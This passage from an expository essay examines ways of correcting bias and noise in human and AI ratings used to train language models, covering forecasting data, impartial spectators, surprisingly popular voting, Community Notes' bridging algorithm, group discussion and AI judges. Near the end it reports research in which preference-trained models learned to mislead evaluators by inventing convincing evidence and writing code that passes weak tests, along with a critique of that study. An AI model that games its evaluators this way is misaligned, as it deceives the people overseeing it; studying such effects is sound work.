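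The fans did much better when the researchers asked them to estimate the difference in points between the two teams. The crowd's predictions were then unbiased and more accurate. Fans who are asked which side to bet on are probably tempted to answer the easier question of which team is better. Estimating the margin makes them consider how much better it is. If the spread is seven points and the estimates average five, the crowd has in effect picked the underdog, even if most fans would have bet on the favourite.

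Asking raters for an estimate instead of a choice corrects bias more than telling them about it, and they don't have to try to be impartial. If a user describes a quarrel, a developer could ask raters what share of the blame the user deserves, then work out which answer is closer to their average. Raters might say 40% while still preferring the answer that doesn't blame the user at all. But there is no known outcome to check the 40% against, and raters who have heard only the user's side may be as biased in their estimates as in their choices.

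### Training, teamwork and talent

Training should give people a better chance of correcting themselves than a single instruction does. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, examined this using data from the same geopolitical tournament as the study of pooling methods. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial that advised them to look at how often similar events happen, average predictions from different sources and avoid errors such as overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to ordinary teams, but not to the groups of superforecasters.

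As in the pooling study, the researchers used a statistical model to divide each improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias was a general tendency to rate change as too likely or too unlikely. About 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups overestimated the chance of one. Information was how much the forecasts varied with what later happened, and noise was the rest of their variation. The table shows how much each part lowered the Brier score for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

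| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

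The organisers designed the tutorial to reduce bias, but nearly 90% of its benefit to individuals came from lower noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to translate a vague hunch such as "very likely" into a consistent number. The result also depends partly on definitions, because their model counts overconfidence as noise, while many psychologists would call it a bias, and the tutorial explicitly warned against it. Training therefore hardly affected the general tendency to expect too much change, but it may have reduced other familiar biases, such as overconfidence.

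The evidence that teamwork reduced bias was stronger than the evidence for training. In the model, the probability that teams were less biased than individuals was at least 99%, while the probability that training reduced bias was 86% among individuals and 77% in teams. But team members could see and challenge each other's forecasts, and the organisers had also warned them about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the advice alone would have reduced bias.

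The estimated reductions in bias were largest for superforecasters but less certain, with probabilities of 73% and 90%. Since the organisers chose these people for their record, the comparison shows the effect of selecting good judges and putting them together. About ten days before the outcome, however, they were more biased than ordinary teams because they put the chance of change too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were taking risks to finish first. A developer who ranks raters against each other could create a similar incentive.

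If training mostly removes noise, it has much the same effect as averaging. With the earlier values (b = 0.5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.2), halving the independent part of each rater's error lowers the mean squared error of one rater from 1.25 to 0.65, but leaves that of the average of a thousand raters at about 0.45. Halving the shared bias lowers the error of one rater only to 1.06, but that of the thousand-rater average to about 0.26. A developer with one rater per answer therefore benefits from any training that makes judgments steadier, while one with a large panel needs training that reduces the shared bias.

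### Judges with nothing to gain

If the people chosen have no stake in a decision, they don't need to suppress their own interest. Economists call such people impartial spectators. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which spectators decide how to divide money between two strangers.

In one experiment, Norwegian 15-year-olds favored themselves when they had a stake in the outcome. Two participants had each earned 50 kroner, so every common view of fairness called for an even split. When each decided how to divide the 100 kroner, they gave the other person less than half on average, though more than a purely selfish person would. A spectator with no money at stake would have had no reason to depart from the even split.

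Spectators can also agree on harder cases. The economist James Konow had students in Los Angeles divide the earnings of two people who had done different amounts of work. The students had full information about the work and nothing to gain, and they mostly paid in proportion to what each person had produced. His later paper, *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Konow 2009), responds to Milton Friedman's remark that a fair price means a high price to the seller and a low one to the buyer. In many theories, people become impartial by knowing less, for example about their own position. Konow argued instead for spectators who know a great deal about the case but have no stake in it, and he used a questionnaire to connect this kind of impartiality with agreement.

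The extent of the agreement depends on the case. Suppose Ann makes 10 items and Bob makes 30, but a lottery sets the price at $5 for each of Ann's items and $1 for each of Bob's. Together they earn $80. An egalitarian thinks they should share the money equally, a meritocrat thinks the split should reflect work but not luck, and a libertarian thinks each should keep what they earned.

| View of fairness | Rule | Ann | Bob |
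|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal shares | $40 | $40 |
| Meritocratic | In proportion to items made | $20 | $60 |
| Libertarian | Keep what each item earned | $50 | $30 |

People applying these rules can differ by $30 over what Ann should get even if they agree on every fact, have nothing to gain, and aren't biased towards Ann or Bob.

To find out how common each view is, Almås and colleagues hired workers online, paired them and gave $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. The money went either to the winner of a lottery or to the better performer. Spectators from the general population of the United States or Norway could then redistribute it. Each spectator decided for only one pair, so the researchers worked out the share holding each view by comparing groups. Suppose 30% of one group split the money equally even when one worker had performed better, and 25% of another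 left it unequal even when only luck had decided who got it. The researchers would then count 30% of spectators as egalitarians, 25% as libertarians and the remaining 45% as meritocrats.

People in both countries accepted more inequality when it came from performance. On a scale from 0 for equal pay to 1 for one worker keeping everything, the difference was about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. Spectators changed their decisions very little when half of any money transferred was lost.

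*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Worldwide, spectators cared much more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of correcting it. Countries differed mainly in whether people thought inequality caused by luck was fair. Meritocrats were most common in the West, while the other two views had substantial support in many countries. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck.

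Some of this disagreement may concern facts as well as values. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who thinks the lottery chose its winner for a reason isn't judging quite the same case as one who thinks it was random. The difference also appears in familiar situations. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise two children's rewards after the same task. The Norwegians were far more inclined to do so.

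Spectators also bring their own history to a case that doesn't affect them. When the Norwegian teenagers divided money between strangers, those from families with low income and little education chose equal shares more often than the others, although they were no more selfish when their own money was involved. Almås and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people who had lost a contest later gave more to the losers of similar contests. A rater who once had their work taken may similarly sympathise with the user, even though the quarrel is between strangers.

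So even after removing self-interest, a developer still has to choose whom to recruit. If half the spectators are meritocrats and the rest are split evenly between the other two views, they will give Ann $32.50 on average. If half are libertarians and the rest are again split evenly, the average will be $40. No one on either panel has anything to gain, and no one on the first panel thinks its average division is fair.

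## Methods that combine the two corrections

Impartial spectators can still disagree about what is fair, so a developer who has removed every rater's self-interest still has to pool their judgments. Some methods combine the two steps. Developers can ask raters to predict other people's judgments and use those predictions in the pooling, give the most weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, or have raters talk in small groups before averaging their judgments.

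### Judging on behalf of another group

In vicarious annotation, raters say how members of a group they don't belong to would rate the same item. The method is meant for pools of raters with too few members of one faction. Suppose most of a developer's raters sympathise with the user who sent the angry email. The developer could ask them which answer a group of managers would choose, then pool these predictions with the raters' own choices. This can reduce factional bias only if raters can predict the judgments of a group they don't belong to.

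In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions on 2,310 YouTube comments about American news videos. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Raters said how offensive they found the comment and predicted how offensive people of other political identities would find it. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

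The table compares two ways of guessing a group's majority verdict. One uses the outsiders' prediction of that verdict, and the other uses the outsiders' own verdict, as if the two groups thought alike.

| Outsiders and the group they predict | General comments: own verdict | General comments: prediction | Abortion: own verdict | Abortion: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
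| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Trying to take the other group's standpoint improved agreement on general comments by at most 0.04 and reduced it on comments about abortion. Independents and Republicans largely agreed on which comments were offensive, but each group overestimated how much the other differed from it. On comments about guns, no prediction scored above 0.04, although the groups' own verdicts didn't agree there either. Each group's majority verdict came from only about six people, so some of the mismatch is noise that no predictor could have avoided.

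Independents and Republicans agreed fairly well with each other about which abortion comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' actual verdicts no better than chance. Noise doesn't explain why they agreed on predictions that were wrong. A developer who checked only whether the predictions were consistent would have thought them good. Averaging more of them would have measured more precisely what Independents and Republicans believe about Democrats.

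Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed these ratings to see whether one group could stand in for others. Independents did best. Their predictions agreed with Republicans' most common answers at 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Democrats' predictions, on a similar scale. Even at 0.35, the predictions are a poor substitute for asking Republicans. The researchers suggest that a developer with a small budget might recruit slightly more Independents, but they warn against this where comments contain coded insults that only the people targeted are likely to notice.

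Asking raters to imagine one particular person seems to cause similar trouble. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot in *EMPA*, a study of how well AI models give emotional support. Annotators read a card describing a person's worries, traits and state of mind, then rated a conversation as that person, answering whether they would feel understood and supported. When the person was, for example, an elite climber or had a rare disease, the annotators fell back on what the researchers call "stereotype-driven role-play". They also disagreed a good deal, and their own values and moods affected the ratings. The researchers concluded that reliable ratings would have to come from people who really resembled each character.

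The pilot is weak evidence because the researchers give no figures and use its conclusion to explain why they didn't rely on human ratings to validate their own automatic score. But its result agrees with the larger study of political groups. Raters asked to speak for the colleague in the quarrel may well speak for a stereotypical ambitious co-worker instead, and a panel of them may agree on what such a person would say.

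### The surprisingly popular answer

Predictions of other people's answers can also help find the right answer, even when most people are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and for an estimate of how many others will give it. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the votes is higher than the average prediction.

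Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in that state. A minority say no, usually because they know the capital is Harrisburg. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, whereas those who say no expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the rule chooses it.

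The reasoning behind the rule involves two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the real world, and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in, and they initially consider the two equally likely. Someone whose information points to yes will put the chance of living in the 90% world at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say yes. By the same calculation, someone whose information points to no predicts 66%.

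| | Real world | World where Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction of how many say yes | 73% | 77% |
| Answer that does better than predicted | No | Yes |

A majority says yes in both worlds, so a majority vote can't distinguish them. The predictions always fall between 60% and 90%, so the actual share of yes votes is below them in one world and above them in the other. Prelec and colleagues prove that, with ideally rational people, the rule always selects the answer best supported by the available evidence, and that no rule based only on votes and confidence can do this. In the real Philadelphia data, people on both sides were about equally confident.

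The researchers tried the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall and 48% fewer on capitals. On general knowledge it made only 14% fewer, because most predictions there were close to an even split, which gave the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

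The art results resemble the reversal of Condorcet's theorem. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, so most people guessed low when they didn't recognise a work. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

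The rule therefore targets a shared bias that comes from a widely known but misleading fact. In the quarrel, suppose 65% of raters choose the supportive answer because they skimmed past the missed meetings. The other 35% noticed them and expect that most people did not. If raters predict on average that 80% will choose the supportive answer, the critical answer is surprisingly popular and wins.

The same numbers could arise without anyone having noticed anything. For example, 35% of raters might like blunt advice while everybody underestimates how common that taste is. The critical answer would still win, but only because of that underestimate. Prelec and colleagues propose using the rule for questions without a checkable answer, such as artistic merit or legal disputes, but their proof assumes that one answer is best. Pandita and colleagues similarly object that a related method by Prelec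 is unsuitable for posts that people can validly judge in different ways.

The rule also works only if some raters recognise the better answer. If every rater prefers flattery and correctly expects everyone else to, the flattering answer is exactly as popular as predicted, so the rule does not reject it. According to Prelec and colleagues, random or 50–50 predictions only move the result towards the majority's choice. A shared stereotype could do more harm, because it would push all the predictions in the same direction. A dishonest rater can help an answer win by predicting few votes for it, although paying raters for honest predictions can discourage this.

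Later work has brought the rule closer to the way developers collect preferences. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extended it from single answers to rankings. Combining votes with predictions recovered the true order significantly better, even when neither the votes nor the predictions were better than random guesses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) found that the rule outperformed classical voting methods even when each person ranked only some of the options. Both papers used questions with a true ranking, which answers to the quarrel may not have.

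### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), deals with factions mainly through its pooling rule. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate how helpful the notes are. In the pilot, called Birdwatch, Twitter originally approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, so a large enough faction could get its own notes approved. In February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

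The algorithm treats a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that rater u gives to note n with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note's status depends only on iₙ. In the original version, a note was "helpful" if iₙ was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or less. Otherwise, the note waited for more ratings.

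The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone. It chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the baseline, leniency and helpfulness terms than on the viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes as much of the variation in ratings as it can to viewpoint. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only when raters with different viewpoints like it.

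Suppose 100 people rate a partisan note and a bridging note. Their past ratings place 90 of them at viewpoint +1 and 10 at −1. All are equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.2. All 90 people at +1 like the partisan note, and all 10 at −1 reject it. In each group, 80% like the bridging note. Ignoring the penalties, the best fit is as follows.

| Note | Favourable ratings, larger side | Favourable ratings, smaller side | Favourable ratings overall | Viewpoint, fₙ | Helpfulness, iₙ |
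|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bridging | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the smaller side. The old 84% rule would have approved the partisan note but not the bridging one, and the new rule does the opposite. In this simplified case, the helpfulness scores would be the same if each side had 50 members. With ordinary averaging, a developer has to balance the factions to cancel their biases, but here the algorithm estimates the factions and adjusts for their sizes.

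Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter compared the two rules in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

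The researchers used this survey to choose the algorithm, so it may overstate how well the algorithm works. A second survey, in April 2022, found a 26% reduction, although it included some notes that scored too low for publication. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, so a note can win support from volunteers with different viewpoints without appealing equally to both parties.

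### How the bridging rule changed the raters

The new rule may also have influenced how people rated. X put a banner on the rating screen explaining that a majority would no longer decide, which gave volunteers a reason to consider what the other side would accept. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the change. Afterwards, the estimated viewpoints of contributors and notes were less sharply divided into two camps. A measure of how clearly contributors split into opposing groups dropped from 0.74 to 0.65. The pattern also held among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't explain all of the change.

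The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, though these interactions followed party lines less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the rewards for rating contributed to the rise. New contributors had to show that their ratings matched the eventual consensus before they could write notes, and it is easier to point out a flaw in a note than to check that all its sources support it.

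Ten independent evaluators also judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study has no comparison group that kept the old rule, so other changes on the platform could have contributed to all these results. It gives some support to the idea that a pooling rule can work as an instruction, but little evidence that the instruction produced better notes.

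### What bridging leaves out

The usual drawback of bridging is that most notes never appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that X published 8.3% of all notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Helpful notes fell from 13.1% of the total in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Many unpublished notes are presumably bad, so these figures alone don't show how many good ones the rule holds back.

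Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, for which they knew how helpful each note was. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a more realistic spread of ratings, in which most people rate few notes, it failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes in every condition, even though every rater was honest. This rose above 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful. Dishonest raters made the results worse, and a minority of 5 to 20% of raters could keep chosen notes from being published.

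These results come from simulations, and the share of helpful notes on the real platform may differ. But the weakness they show matters for rating AI answers, because the algorithm needs many overlapping ratings to separate a note's helpfulness from its raters' viewpoints, and users who rate only their own conversations don't provide them. To apply bridging to the quarrel, a developer would have to show the same answers to people who sympathise with the user and people who sympathise with the colleague.

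Notes on some subjects also bridge divisions more easily than notes on others. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about fraud do well because people on both sides recognise a scam. Words such as "giveaway" and "ethereum" were typical of published notes near the centre, while Serbian and French political terms were typical of partisan ones. The study also found that 71.2% of notes fell in their author's own camp, compared with 50% by chance. It measured viewpoints on two scales, whereas the algorithm that Truong and colleagues describe uses one. A note might therefore bridge one division and still be on one side of another.

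A true claim can fail because one side dislikes it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that accurate but politically sensitive notes often miss the threshold, and that notes on high-stakes topics are especially likely to disappear after X has displayed them. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of notes in several languages, says that bridging favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect claims that are checkable but contentious. The same could happen with Meta's version, which also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past, according to the company's guide, *Community Notes*.

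X can leave a disputed post without a note, but a model has to give the user some answer. If a developer trained it only on answers that both sides liked, it would probably learn a good deal about scams but little about quarrels. It might also learn to avoid blaming anyone, because a vague answer is less likely to offend either side.

Bridging doesn't correct a bias that both sides share. If the user's sympathisers and the colleague's sympathisers all prefer longer answers, the viewpoint numbers can't explain this preference, so the algorithm counts it as helpfulness. The algorithm also removes raters whose verdicts too often differ from its first results, so it would probably remove anyone who consistently resisted a taste that everyone else shared. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, such filters removed about half of the raters and ratings.

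### Discussion before pooling

Raters can also correct one another directly. Hume thought that conversation helps people form a common standard of judgment, but statisticians usually want people to judge separately so that their errors stay independent. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, found a way to get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment. They asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, then gave their own estimates again.

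The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the original individual answers. Even the average of four group answers, from discussions among 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

Lower noise can't be the main explanation, because an average of thousands of separate estimates has very little independent error. If each group's answer has a shared bias d and an independent error with variance v, then by the earlier formula the average of g groups has an expected squared error of d² + v/g.

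With the earlier shared bias of 0.5 and no correlation between raters, a thousand separate raters have an error of about 0.25, nearly all of it from the bias. The table shows what groups would achieve if v were 0.4.

| Shared bias after discussion, d | One group | Four groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rises to 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

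Four groups beat the thousand raters only if discussion reduces the shared part of the error. Discussion could do this by spreading a relevant fact or by getting people to drop wild guesses that all miss in the same direction. The table also shows why a developer should keep the groups separate. One big discussion gives a single answer, with no others to average out its mistakes.

Other evidence is less favourable to letting people influence each other. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, some researchers have found that crowds do worse when participants can communicate, presumably because their errors become related. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 people answer the same factual questions five times, and some could see other people's estimates between rounds. Those who could gave increasingly similar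 answers and grew more confident, but did not become more accurate as a group.

The two experiments differ in several ways, but an important difference is probably that people in the groups of five could give reasons, whereas those in the earlier experiment saw only numbers. People who see only numbers can tell that others disagree with them, but not whether the others know something they don't. The organised forecasting teams, whose members could challenge each other's reasoning, also showed less bias than people working alone.

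In the quarrel, suppose one rater in five notices the missed meetings and everyone else prefers the supportive answer. If raters vote separately, the supportive answer wins by about 80% to 20%. If they first talk in groups of five, the chance that a group has at least one member who noticed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the members who noticed always persuade the rest of their group, about two thirds of the groups will choose the critical answer, and it will win a majority vote among groups.

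The arithmetic is the same if one rater in five has misread the message but argues well. Discussion helps when the rater who is right is more persuasive than the one who is wrong. This is more likely when the rater who is right can point to evidence, such as a line in the user's message, than when raters disagree about how much a humiliating email matters.

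## Biases that survive both corrections

Raters who talk in small groups can share a fact that one of them has noticed, but talking won't help if they have all missed it. The table shows how much pooling, instruction and the two together can reduce seven kinds of error.

| Source of error | Pooling | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Removes most of it | Removes some | Remove most of it |
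| Factional bias | Cancels it if the pool is balanced | Removes it where guidelines settle the dispute | Reduce it if the pool is balanced and the guidelines are sound |
| Self-agreement bias | Cancels it only if balanced outsiders do the rating | Probably removes little | Depend on who does the rating |
| Shared taste | Leaves it | Removes some if the instruction is specific | Leave whatever the instruction misses |
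| Shared ignorance | Leaves it unless some raters know better | Leaves it unless the instruction supplies the facts | Leave it unless someone supplies the facts |
| Biased recruitment | Leaves it unless the developer reweights the groups | Removes a little | Leave it where a group is missing |
| Biased guidelines | Leaves it | Causes it | Leave it |

### Errors that depend on who is rating

Both corrections reduce noise, so combining them adds little when the panel is large. For factional bias, the combination works best when the developer uses the guidelines to settle only the points on which it has good grounds, and leaves the rest to a balanced pool of raters.

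Self-agreement bias depends mainly on who does the rating. Asking raters to be fair probably changes little, as in the death-penalty experiment. A balanced group of outside raters removes the bias, but they may still reward kindness.

Biased recruitment is harder to repair afterwards. Suppose a pool has 90 raters who sympathise with the user and 10 who sympathise with the colleague, and the developer wants the two groups to count equally. Giving each group half the total weight does this, but the average is then only as steady as one from 36 equally weighted raters, because ten people carry half the weight. If the pool contains nobody from the second group, reweighting cannot help. The developer could ask the other raters to predict what that group would say, but such predictions barely helped when researchers tried them with political groups.

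Averaging keeps any bias that the guidelines add. A developer could look for such a bias by having two teams write guidelines separately and comparing the resulting verdicts. Two teams from the same company may still overlook the same thing.

### Length, confidence and fluency

A shared taste is a liking for a feature that doesn't make an answer better. If the supportive answer to the quarrel is longer and sounds more certain than the critical one, most raters may prefer it for those reasons, even if they have no view about the email.

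In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what raters reward. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts for overall quality, and another marked specific errors in them. Quality scores dropped most when a model refused a reasonable request, and much less when it made factual errors.

The researchers then had models write 1,500 answers under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found when they carefully checked a sample themselves, and they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this could be because sounding confident raised the scores or because good answers seemed more confident.

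The effect remained even though the researchers had combined several ratings of each answer. Instructions also had limits. In a separate check, the researchers showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, despite explicit instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression of the answers had apparently affected their factuality ratings.

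A preference for fluent or complex language is harder to classify. Complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with rated quality, but the researchers also counted fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, so a rater who trusts complex language may be using a clue that is often right. It is also debatable whether a preference shared by every human should count as a bias at all, but a preference for confidence is easier to criticise when it makes people miss errors.

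More recent studies suggest that preferences for length and formatting vary widely between judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, choosing it between 73% and 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average on the same sample. Two people are too few to establish how most raters would choose, but the result suggests that AI judges can favor formatting more than the people they replace.

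Three of Soumik's judges also preferred answers padded to nearly three times their original length, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All five usually chose a complete answer over one cut off partway. In a different setup, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that AI judges ranked the longer answer higher only 53.7% of the time. People have also preferred longer answers, both in the comparison of written and spoken answers and among the lawyers who judged legal work.

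### Telling a judge which bias to avoid

Instructions that name a bias reduce some biases much more than others. Yin, Wu and colleagues tested this on three AI judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). To test for undue respect for authority, for example, they added invented citations to wrong answers but not to correct ones. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer, first without a warning about the bias being tested and then with one.

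| Bias named in the warning | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 79% → 91% | 71% → 83% | 51% → 75% |
| Confident wording | 99% → 99% | 92% → 96% | 93% → 96% |
| Length | 94% → 95% | 95% → 94% | 76% → 75% |
| Polished formatting | 98% → 97% | 95% → 95% | 91% → 91% |

The warning about citations helped all three judges, but the warnings about length and formatting had almost no effect. One likely reason is that a judge can pick out a citation and ignore it, as the mock jurors did with inadmissible evidence, but can't do the same with length, which is a property of the whole answer.

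Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its first verdict for the named bias and then decide again. This raised Gemma's accuracy on length from 76% to 92%. It was less effective against invented citations. The review corrected 28 of Claude's 106 initial errors in these cases, compared with 62 for the advance warning. The reviewing judge typically recognised that a citation was invented but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

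Asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias" reduced its length bias less than asking about length specifically. Its accuracy on length was 94.8% with the general request, 98.6% when the researchers named length, and 94.0% with no review. For some other biases, the general request worked about as well as the specific one.

These tests may overstate how well the warnings work. In the tests for citations, confidence and formatting, the wrong answer always had the suspicious feature, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored 100% on the citation test. A developer would also need to try correct answers with real citations to find out whether the warning makes a judge too suspicious. The results don't show that human raters would respond the same way. People still favoured attractive applicants after researchers warned them about this bias.

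### Errors that evaluators cannot see

An impartial rater who wants to be accurate can still approve a wrong answer if the error is too hard to find. Training a model on such a rater's approval can make this more likely, because the model gets the same reward for hiding an error as for avoiding it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge answers from before and after preference training. Readers had three minutes per answer, programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

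The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers. The researchers trained the story model once with a reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing two easy tests.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
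| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. The readers used all their time in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the evaluators hadn't become lazy. The trained story model was better at inventing convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

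By Condorcet's theorem, this could make a panel less reliable than a single evaluator. Suppose eleven evaluators vote independently and every wrong answer is equally convincing. If each evaluator accepts a wrong answer 41.0% of the time, the majority accepts it about 27% of the time, so pooling protects the developer. If each accepts it 65.1% of the time, the majority accepts it about 85% of the time, so pooling makes the problem worse.

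Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, describes two serious flaws in the story experiment. The code shortened the stories so much that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never received the stories at all. The story model could therefore learn to give convincing answers much more easily than correct ones. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation, although their paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

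When the reviewers reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary preference training misleads people, but the two sets of results together illustrate how much the effect of training depends on whether the judge and the model have the facts.

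### What supplies missing knowledge

Adding raters helps with ignorance only if some raters know more than the rest and the pooling rule lets their knowledge count. The surprisingly popular rule and discussion can both sometimes do this. If no rater knows the answer, the developer has to change what information the raters can get.

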